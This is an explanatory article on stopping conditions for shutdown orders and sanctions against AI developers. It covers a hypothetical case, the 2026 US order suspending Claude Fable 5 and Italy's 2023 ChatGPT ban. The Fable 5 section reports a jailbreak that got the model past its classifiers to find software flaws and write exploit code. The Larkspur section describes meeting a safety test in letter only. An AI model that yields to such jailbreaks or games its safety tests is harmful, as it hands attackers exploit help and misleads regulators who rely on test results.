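# Stopping conditions set in advance for forced shutdowns, sanctions and other coercion against AI developers and systems

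## What stopping conditions are and why they are set in advance

A *coercive external intervention* occurs when an outside party forces an AI developer or system to stop or change, by legal order, sanction, sabotage or force. In June 2026, for example, a US government order took Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, offline. A ministry can also forbid suppliers to deal with a company, a group of states can impose sanctions, and a hostile intelligence service can sabotage a data centre.

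A stopping condition is a rule that the party taking a coercive action sets beforehand for how the action will end. Aviation and drilling regulators, and the states that write international sanctions, developed such rules long before anyone applied them to AI. There are three main kinds. An *exit condition* is a fact that ends the intervention once it becomes true. A *mandate limit* restricts the intervention's purpose, target, means or duration. A *review point* is a date or event at which a named body must decide whether the intervention continues. The authority has to state all of them in advance so that those subject to the intervention can plan for its end, which they could not do if a minister decided in the fourth month to stop it.

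### An invented shutdown order

Suppose a regulator discovers that a chat model made by Larkspur, a fictional company, gives users working instructions for breaking into the control systems of waterworks. The regulator orders Larkspur to suspend public access to the model, and the regulator's lawyers write three clauses into the order.

Under the exit condition, the suspension ends once an independent laboratory has put 500 requests for such instructions to a repaired version of the model, in wordings that Larkspur has not seen, and has obtained usable help no more than twice. The mandate limits confine the order to this one model and to public access, so the regulator may not touch Larkspur's other products or take its files. They also include a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a measure on a set date unless somebody renews it. The regulator can renew this order, which otherwise expires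 after 180 days. At the review point on day 60, the regulator's board must meet, hear the laboratory and the company, and vote on whether to continue the suspension.

Each of these clauses would be inadequate alone. With only the 180-day limit, an unrepaired model could return to service on day 181. With only the exit condition, the suspension could last forever if no useful model could pass the test. With only the vote on day 60, Larkspur would spend two months guessing what the board wants to see.

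The lawyers also have three smaller terms to decide. A *default rule* would settle whether the order lapses or continues if the board lacks a quorum on day 60. A *relaxation condition* would loosen the suspension by one step, for instance by letting Larkspur reopen the model to vetted customers after an interim test. A *snapback* procedure would let the regulator restore a lifted suspension within a day if the fault came back, without restarting the process.

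### What can be undone

The value of a stopping condition depends on *reversibility*, meaning how fully and how quickly someone can undo the effects of an action, or of ending it. For AI, reversibility depends largely on the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has a copy can run the model.

| Intervention | What returns when it ends | What stays lost |
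|---|---|---|
| Suspending access | The service, quickly, since the developer still has the weights | Revenue, and customers who moved to a rival |
| Cutting off suppliers or customers | The legal right to trade | Contracts and places in the queue for chips |
| Halting a training run | The run, from its last saved state | Time, and the use of reserved machines |
| Seizing the weights | The weights, if the authority hands them back | Secrecy, if anyone copied them meanwhile |
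| Deleting every copy of the weights | Nothing; the developer must train again | The model, since a new run gives a similar one at best |
| Destroying a data centre | Nothing; the owner must rebuild | Buildings, machines, possibly lives |

Ending a measure can be harder to undo than imposing it. If Larkspur publishes its weights the day after the suspension ends, anyone can download them, and no later order can recover every copy. The suspension would then have been the regulator's last chance to prevent the release, even though it had seemed reversible.

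Deleting weights and suspending access also differ in what they require of the developer. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling separates brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys something regardless of what the other side wants, and it can only accomplish what needs no cooperation. Coercion gets the other side to act through pain that it can avoid by acting. His example is the hold a policeman uses to walk a prisoner to jail, which hurts only when the prisoner stops walking. Destroying a data centre has its full effect at once and leaves the owner nothing to comply with, so there is no exit condition to write. It still makes sense to limit the mandate by specifying which site may be attacked, by what means and how many times.

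The same instrument can serve either purpose. Schelling observes that jail, for example, may confine a criminal or frighten others out of crime. The Larkspur order serves both purposes to some degree, because it keeps the instructions from the public whatever the company does and also presses the company to make a repair. If the regulator wanted only to withhold the instructions, it would need to know little more than when the hazard had gone. To get the repair, it must also persuade Larkspur that the model will return to service once the repair is made.

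### Why a threat needs an assurance

Writers on coercion call that persuasion *assurance*. It is the promise, paired with a threat, that a target which complies will escape the punishment or see it end. Schelling illustrates this with a gunman in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book. "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if the listener believes that standing still will keep him alive, because otherwise he has no reason to stand still.

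Assurance is easy in deterrence, where the aim is to keep the target from starting something. Each day that the target holds back and nobody attacks confirms the promise. Assurance is much harder in what Schelling called *compellence*, where the coercer wants the target to do something and usually has to start hurting it first. The promise to stop is then about the future, and the target can judge it only by the coercer's word and past record. A shutdown order is compellence, because the suspension is already running when Larkspur has to decide whether to spend money on the repair.

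Schelling draws several practical requirements from this difference. A demand needs a deadline, because without one it never falls due. The deadline must leave enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. The pressure must also be timed to match the demand. A threat to bomb next Thursday doesn't work if the other side has until next month to leave. The coercer must be able to stop or reverse the action when the target complies. If compliance means sustained good behaviour, the coercer also needs some kind of pledge or the ability to resume the action.

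He also warns that starting a campaign disturbs the situation and brings surprises, which tempt a government to re-examine its aims and change them halfway through. This is probably the best reason for setting stopping conditions in advance. A regulator that has just taken a model offline has new powers, new information and a worried public, so it is badly placed to decide impartially what would be enough to end the shutdown.

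In "Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't" (*International Security*, 2024), the political scientist Reid Pauly named this problem the *assurance dilemma*. Steps that strengthen a threat tend to weaken the assurance that goes with it. Pauly argues that even a severe and fully credible threat can fail if the target does not believe the assurance, whereas he notes that most explanations of why coercion works focus on the threat's credibility and severity.

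This could happen to Larkspur if the regulator brings in the defence ministry and two foreign governments to take the model offline in more places. Those three parties could then keep up the pressure after the regulator is satisfied. The ministry may also attach its own demand to the suspension, such as access to the model for the army, so that the repair would no longer be enough to end it. South Africa's government similarly expected in the 1980s that sanctions over apartheid would continue whatever it did about its nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain by giving them up. Larkspur may also fear that if it opens its records to prove the repair, the regulator will discover other faults and issue a second order.

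A coercer can reduce each of these fears by tying each demand to a separate penalty, showing that it controls its partners, and telling the target what the coercer already knows. These steps are easier to take before the measure starts than after.

### Evidence from a survey experiment

Matthew Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), proposed a theory of what makes assurances believable and tested it on the American public. They argue that power makes a coercer's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a strong coercer can more easily carry out a threat and also more easily make another demand once the target has given way. A reputation for leaving compliant targets alone should make the assurance more believable without weakening the threat.

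In March 2018 the researchers presented a nationally representative sample of 1,028 US respondents with an imagined crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens to harass American forces in the region if it refuses. The researchers randomly varied which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or gone back to press for more. Acting as policy advisers, respondents judged how likely China was to act if the United States refused, how likely it was to act even if the United States gave in, and how firmly the United States should resist.

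Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.18. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Chinese superiority also reduced resistance, because in this scenario it raised belief in the threat more than it lowered belief in the assurance.

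These effects are modest, and the case was hypothetical. China's record alone accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how firmly people wanted to resist. The respondents were members of the public, who may respond differently from the board of a company whose product is offline. Cebul and colleagues expect elites to respond in the same direction, perhaps with a different strength, but they did not survey any.

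Two of their remarks are still relevant to shutdown orders. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could make the threat more believable. They suggest that when a threat is already almost certain to be carried out, extra power may do little except make the assurance less believable. A government's threat is close to that certain when it orders a company on its own territory to switch off a server. They also expect assurances to matter most when future disputes are likely to resemble the present one. An AI developer releases a new model every few months, and the regulator can make the same demands about each one.

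### The target's choice in numbers

Cebul and colleagues state their theory in words, but the target's choice can be written as a short inequality. Let *S* be the target's loss if the measure stays in place, and *C* its loss from complying. If the target defies the order, the measure stays with probability *d*. If the target complies, the authority lifts the measure with probability *r*. Both probabilities are the target's own estimates, so *r* can be low even when the authority fully intends to lift the measure.

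Defiance has an expected cost of *dS*. Compliance costs *C* for certain, plus *S* in the cases where the authority keeps the measure anyway, which makes *C* + (1 − *r*)*S*. The target complies only if the second sum is smaller than the first, that is, if

*C* < (*d* + *r* − 1)*S*.

With *S* = 100, *C* = 30 and *d* = 0.9, Larkspur complies only if it puts the chance of release after a repair above 0.4. If the regulator doubles the pressure to *S* = 200, the required chance falls only to 0.25. Raising *S* further never brings it below 0.1, which is 1 − *d*, the chance of relief without complying. If Larkspur expects only that same chance after a repair, the size of the penalty makes no difference to its choice.

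Doubling the pressure can even backfire, which is a simple case of the assurance dilemma. If Larkspur starts with *r* = 0.45, the right-hand side is 35 and it makes the repair. Suppose the regulator then doubles *S* by bringing in partners, and Larkspur cuts its estimate of *r* to 0.2 because more parties must now agree to a release. The right-hand side falls to 20, and Larkspur refuses a repair it would have made under the milder order.

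The inequality also shows why irreversible measures are a poor way to apply pressure once they have been used. If an authority has already deleted the weights, *r* is zero for that loss, the right-hand side cannot be positive, and the loss gives the developer no reason to do anything. The *threat* of deletion can still coerce, and deleting one company's weights can coerce another company that sees it happen.

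The model is crude. It assumes that the target is indifferent to risk, and it leaves out the chance of further demands and the benefit to the public of keeping a dangerous AI system offline. A regulator whose main aim is to protect people may be right to keep a suspension in place even if it will never persuade the developer to comply.

### The case against binding oneself

If assurance matters this much, an authority should commit itself as tightly as it can. One reasonable objection comes from Schelling, who thought that vague demands, though harder to understand, are sometimes less embarrassing to meet. A government that gives in to a public, exact ultimatum has visibly submitted, and it may resist for that reason alone. A company has less pride at stake than a state and can present a repair as a routine update. It also needs to tell its engineers what to build, so vagueness probably hurts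 a regulator more than it helps.

A condition set in advance may also fail to cover facts nobody foresaw. In the third week of the suspension, the regulator finds that the Larkspur model also helps users make a nerve agent. The exit condition covers only waterworks, so the regulator must let the model back once the laboratory's tests come out well. A more flexible order would have let the regulator add the new problem to the exit condition.

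If a new problem arises, the regulator can issue a second order with its own evidence and exit condition. This is slower, and the regulator may need a short emergency power to cover the gap. But it has to justify the new demand openly, whereas a flexible order would let it extend the old one without explanation. The assurance also doesn't have to be perfect. In the example above, Larkspur complies at any *r* over 0.4, so the regulator can keep some discretion for real surprises, provided the company does not expect it to find one every time.

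A target can also wait. If Larkspur thinks the suspension will probably lapse on day 180, it may spend its money on lawyers and wait until then. The model represents this as a lower *d*. At *d* = 0.5, the company will act only if it puts the probability of its release above 0.8. At *d* = 0.3, that probability would have to be above 1, so even a certain release would not persuade it to act.

This objection is strong against a date that frees the target automatically, but much weaker against a date on which somebody must decide. If a board meets on day 60, finds no repair and renews the suspension, Larkspur has gained nothing by waiting and has taken two more months of losses. The drawback is that a board which can always renew may also renew against a company that has done everything it promised, which lowers *r*. The exit condition must therefore end the suspension automatically when the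 laboratory issues its certificate, with the board voting only if the certificate has not come.

The hardest objection to answer is that a target can meet the conditions in letter only. Larkspur could train its model to refuse anything resembling the test requests without removing the underlying ability. It could also test the order's limits by reopening access for a few "trial partners" and calling it a mistake if anyone complains. Schelling describes this kind of probing at length and doubts that anyone can draft a commitment tight enough to rule it out. He also explains why choosing a better condition only partly solves the problem. An authority can demand actions, such as installing a filter, which are easy to check but may achieve nothing. If it instead demands results, such as a model that no longer helps intruders, the two sides can argue for months about whether they have been achieved.

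Unseen test wordings and an outside laboratory narrow the gap between a condition's letter and its purpose, and a snapback clause covers some of what they miss. Keeping everything discretionary would not close the gap either, because a board that decides case by case has to judge the same repair on the same imperfect evidence, and the developer trusts it less in the meantime. Roger Myerson (2007), in *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence*, similarly argues that international limits on a great power's use of force may increase the influence that its strength gives it, because others can then believe its promises. That is a theorist's argument about armies, and it is uncertain how far it applies to regulators. The risk of honouring a badly drawn condition depends a good deal on who holds the model's weights. While Larkspur alone holds them, the harm from lifting a suspension by mistake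 is limited to what the model does before the regulator suspends it again. Once the weights are published, the regulator can no longer stop the model's use by suspending it.

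## The 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic sold access to Claude Fable 5 over the internet and never released the weights, so the US government could take the model offline worldwide in one evening by writing to a single company, and allow it back eighteen days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order without setting terms for ending it. He and Anthropic worked those out while the model was offline.

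### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. The company said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to defend computer systems. The public version, Fable 5, ran behind *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) adds that these classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

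Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). He barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to a Bloomberg report, published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the ban would last "until further notice" and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

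Anthropic says that the order took effect immediately, but the law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had finished by midnight, according to the think tank R Street. Its other models stayed available.

That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On Monday, 15 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department, and the talks continued almost daily. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what would persuade him to restore access. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5, asked a federal court to strike the order down.

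Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July. When Anthropic published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on the day the controls ended, it was still coordinating with the government over when its other trusted partners, at home and abroad, would regain access to Mythos 5.

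### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, normally publishes rules and lists, and exporters check whether their products need a licence. BIS can instead use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

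Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also allow BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the department had used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

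The order's form explains much of what it lacked. Because the letter was a private notice, Lutnick could issue it without making any evidence public. It also required a licence indefinitely instead of suspending the models for a set period, so it would remain in force until someone withdrew it. The official remedy was to obtain a licence, and Lutnick explained how to apply, but the members of Congress still had to ask him what criteria an application would have to meet and how long a decision would take. Case-by-case licensing also suits a chip maker with a few dozen foreign buyers much better than a service that, by Anthropic's count, reached hundreds of millions of people.

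The licence route was also slow because applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order itself had gone through no interagency review and had needed none, S&P Global (2026) reported. Fewer departments had to agree to impose the requirement than to grant an exception to it, so Anthropic's quickest way out was to persuade Lutnick himself. Lutnick could probably have put an end date or a test for lifting the requirement in his first letter, since he wrote conditions of his own into the next two.

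President Trump's Executive Order 14,409 of 2 June created a voluntary scheme under which developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. It expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Perez points out that it also gave no legal basis for the directive and did not specify who could order a halt to a model already in use.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether Lutnick had the power he used. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or code. It adds that the government would probably reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers, which makes access almost equivalent to receiving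 the technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework at least plausible on its face but doubted that it covered remote use. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit produced no ruling on the question.

### The government's reasons

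In his 12 June letter, Lutnick gave only the legal ground, a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He cited no incident or test result.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result of the jailbreak as comparable to a working cyber weapon and the export control as a last resort. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also said Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning.

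In July, Kessler gave a different account, telling the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Asked who had made the evaluation, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Semafor reported a further concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

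These reasons call for different remedies. If the problem was a jailbreak, a better filter would solve it. If it was a Mythos customer with ties to China, a filter would do little, since Mythos had fewer safeguards, and the remedy would be to vet customers. If officials mainly objected to how Anthropic had treated their warning, they would want promises about its future conduct. A written exit condition would have forced Lutnick to choose among these remedies or list all three. Without one, Anthropic's engineers could build a filter and still not know whether it was what the government wanted.

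### Anthropic's objections

On the evening of the order, Anthropic objected that the government had not given it a specific national security concern in writing and had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than the model generally. The company claimed that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

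Anthropic added on 30 June that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. It reported that three less capable models, one of its own and two from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model it tested on the exploit reproduced the code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older models. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

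All of these comparisons are Anthropic's own, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. The 80 or so cybersecurity specialists supported its position publicly, but their open letter does not replace independent tests. Even if the comparisons are right, they cover only what Amazon's researchers happened to get from the model. An official could reasonably fear that someone who had found one way past the filters of a model with Mythos's abilities would find more.

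Anthropic's second objection does not depend on its test results. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it said so when it released Fable 5. If one narrow jailbreak justifies recalling a model, then every leading model could be recalled. Yet according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. He also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, celebrated the order. A company in that position could suspect that no fix would satisfy the government.

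The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a transparent process and decisions based on technical facts.

### How the two sides settled the terms

US officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had addressed the government's security concerns, according to people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and whose account appeared in Fortune (2026). This assurance resembled an exit condition, but the officials alone would decide whether Anthropic had met it, and they had no deadline for deciding.

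Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both claims rest on Anthropic's announcement, and Spencer Fane repeats them without adding evidence.

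This is weaker proof of repair than the laboratory test in the Larkspur order. The 99% figure describes how the classifier handles one known technique. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts it made or how the classifier handles variations on the technique, which an attacker would try next. If CAISI's researchers thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong as well, their reported verdict can't be what distinguished the model Lutnick banned from the one he released.

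The government partly eased the controls in a letter of 26 June. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners. He cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards for releases, but Axios found it unclear how the company had met the original concerns. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the scope of the controls if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time.

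He addressed that letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, who had joined the negotiations in person. Chief executive Dario Amodei stayed out of the details, which reduced friction, according to Fortune. Personal relations, which no exit condition can measure, may therefore have had some influence on when the order ended.

In his letter of 30 June, parts of which Spencer Fane quotes, Lutnick withdrew the controls and recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

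- to look for security risks on its own initiative and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Steptoe, another law firm, summarises the three terms in much the same way. They do not include the new classifier. Each is a promise of continuing conduct, so Anthropic can never finish performing it. For such cases, Schelling advised taking a pledge or keeping the ability to resume coercion, and Lutnick did both. Under the letter, Commerce may bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lutnick set no criteria for either event, and Anthropic has no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

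Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It offers the government early access to new models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, give the testers computing capacity, and share its threat reports with the government before publishing them. The company describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it did not make all of these commitments in exchange for the return of Fable 5. The order concerned only two models, but the settlement covers every important future model. This wider scope is the extra demand a target fears in Pauly's assurance dilemma, though Anthropic presented it as an offer.

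The settlement also changed what the executive order meant for other developers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know that if they stay outside the voluntary scheme, the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to government-approved partners, although no export order required it to do so.

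One part of the settlement might supply better conditions for a future order. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
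- how easily others can find it.

A regulator could use such a scale to set the level that triggers a suspension and the level to which a repair must lower the score. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same. The developers drafting the scale would be subject to it, so an agency that adopted it would need to check the levels they had set.

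### What the missing terms cost

| Term | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit condition | None in writing | None for Fable 5 | Controls end |
| Limit on target | Two named models | The same, with exemptions for Mythos 5 | No longer needed |
| Limit on duration | None: "until further notice" | None | No longer needed |
| Review point | None reported | None reported | None reported |
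| If nobody acts | Models stay restricted | Fable 5 stays restricted | Models stay available |
| Power to tighten again | Not needed | Whenever circumstances change; the list at any time | If circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its word |

The only limit Lutnick set in June was on which models the order covered. It worked, because customers could keep using Anthropic's other products and the company could offer them as substitutes. He did a poor job of defining which people the order covered. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that a control on foreign nationals could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the fault. Lutnick did not exempt the company's foreign staff until 26 June, two weeks into the repair.

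The order's open-ended term did the most damage to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. The company had filed confidentially for the offering weeks earlier, and investors had to value it without knowing when one of its main products would return. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, put its bad-case valuation for Anthropic 90 days after listing at about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion afterwards, while its median stayed near $1.1 trillion. Its worst-case date for the offering moved from April 2028 back into 2027 after the ban ended. These are one forecaster's estimates, not measured losses, but one would expect a ban with no end date to make the bad outcomes much worse and leave the most likely one about the same. FutureSearch thought the return of the models undid between half and three-quarters of this damage, with the rest remaining because the government could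 issue another such order.

Customers had less information than Anthropic and no seat in the talks. Legion claimed that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, as Rob Thubron reported in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. A company like that should start rebuilding its product on another model immediately if it expects the ban to last six months, but wait if it expects the ban to last a week. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, observes that ordinary contracts provide for short outages and permanent loss but seldom for anything in between, such as this suspension. Even a review date would have helped customers plan.

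Since the repair, the new classifier has flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes those requests to the older Opus 4.8. A precise exit condition could have included a limit on these false alarms as well as a minimum share of attacks blocked.

The government's losses are harder to measure. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems went without it for two weeks, and some in allied countries for longer. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Lutnick also had to justify the order to Congress and in court without a published finding to support it.

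The government did, however, get what it asked for quickly. A Commerce Department spokesman boasted that it had taken two weeks, and nothing in the record shows that a written exit condition would have produced the classifier any sooner. The inequality in the previous section suggests why. Suppose, with invented figures, that the repair and the promises cost Anthropic a twentieth of what it would lose if the ban stayed, and that the ban had a 95% chance of staying if the company refused. Anthropic would then comply as long as it believed that doing so gave it more than a 10% chance of release, and a vague oral assurance is enough to support that belief.

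Vagueness will probably lead the government into more disputes, as Cebul and colleagues would expect, and Anthropic's next release will raise the same questions about jailbreaks and foreign users. Other developers have seen that a company can satisfy the government's concerns and still be at risk of a second order on unstated grounds. If they conclude that reporting a fault invites a shutdown, they have a reason not to report faults. That would hurt the government most, because it depends on developers and their partners to discover them.

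Perez views the end of the episode more favorably, describing the restoration as staged and conditional on evidence. Most laws on stopping AI systems barely address restoration, and none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies when a halted system may resume. He is right about the order of events. Trusted users regained access first, then the repair was made, and then everyone else regained access. But Anthropic and its customers learned of each stage only when it arrived, so they could not plan for it.

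### Since the controls ended

By early October 2026 the controls had apparently not returned. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes Anthropic's share offering prospectus, in which the company treats the controls as lifted and warns investors that similar actions could occur in future.

Congress had not turned the procedure into law either. Perez, writing on 4 October, found no federal statute that sets out who may halt an AI system, and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, was still a bill. Kessler had told the House in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of advanced models. The executive order gave officials until August to design a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Spencer Fane expected the calibration of the benchmarks in that process to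 determine how often orders like Lutnick's recur. However, a developer cannot check its model against a classified benchmark, and the full terms of Anthropic's three commitments were still undisclosed when Spencer Fane wrote in July.

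## National suspensions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. While ChatGPT was still offline there, the authority published a numbered list of the steps that would bring it back, which Lutnick did not do in 2026. ChatGPT returned about four weeks after the ban. South Korea and three South-East Asian governments have since also ended suspensions of other chatbots within weeks, on looser terms.

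### The emergency order of 30 March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry that soon went well beyond the leak. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the Garante later fined OpenAI, lists four complaints: OpenAI did not properly tell people that it was using their data; it had not shown the legal basis that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for training its models on that data; ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people; and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it meant the service for people over 13.

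On 30 March, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an emergency order on his own that barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the ban took effect when OpenAI received the order, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked its Italian users itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

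An order that the president signs alone lapses unless the Garante's full panel ratifies it within a month (Scudiero, 2023, *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*). This rule favours the target of the order and makes the three other panel members review the decision early. The panel ratified the order on 8 April. After that, the ban had no end date, and OpenAI still had no list of the changes it had to make.

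The list of conditions came out of talks with OpenAI. The company offered a meeting on 3 April, its managers spoke to the panel by video on 5 April, and over the next two days it wrote to ask for an end to the ban. The panel adopted the conditions on 11 April, twelve days after Stanzione's order. Even in this case, the fullest published example for an AI system, the authority acted first and wrote the exit conditions afterwards. By then it knew what OpenAI had offered to do, which probably made the conditions easier to meet.

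### The nine conditions

Under the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), OpenAI had to take nine measures, seven of them before ChatGPT could return.

| Measure | Due | What an official could check at once | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining how OpenAI trains on personal data | 30 April | The notice | Whether people who never use ChatGPT would see it |
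| 2 and 6. Let non-users and users object to training on their data | 30 April | The forms | What OpenAI did with an objection |
| 3. Let people correct false output about themselves, or erase the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | The form | Whether ChatGPT stopped repeating the error |
| 4. Show users the notice before they sign up | 30 April | The link | Very little |
| 5. Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and cite consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | The wording | Whether the new basis was lawful |
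| 7. Ask users their age and turn away minors | 30 April | The age gate | Whether users told the truth |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age checks, and start them by 30 September | 31 May | Nothing yet | The whole duty |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the press, on radio and television and online, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Nothing yet | The whole duty |

The panel decided in advance that the ban would be suspended on the day OpenAI met the first seven conditions. It did not have to vote again, so it could not demand further conditions by withholding a vote. In the first section's inequality, this raised *r*, the company's estimate of its chance of release. The panel reserved the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI carried out the measures badly, and its inquiry into past breaches continued despite the suspension.

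It did not say who would certify that OpenAI had met the conditions. The company only had to report by 30 April what it had done.

Nothing on the list concerned the leak. OpenAI said it had fixed the leak on the day it found it, ten days before the ban. The Garante also did not require OpenAI to retrain a model or make ChatGPT more accurate. This closely fits Schelling's distinction between demanding actions and demanding results. The Garante had complained about a result, false statements about real people, but settled for an action, providing a form on which those people could complain.

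### The return on 28 April

OpenAI told the Garante on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions. It restored access the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023). An official could read a notice and test a form in an afternoon, but could not find out that quickly whether OpenAI honoured the requests people submitted.

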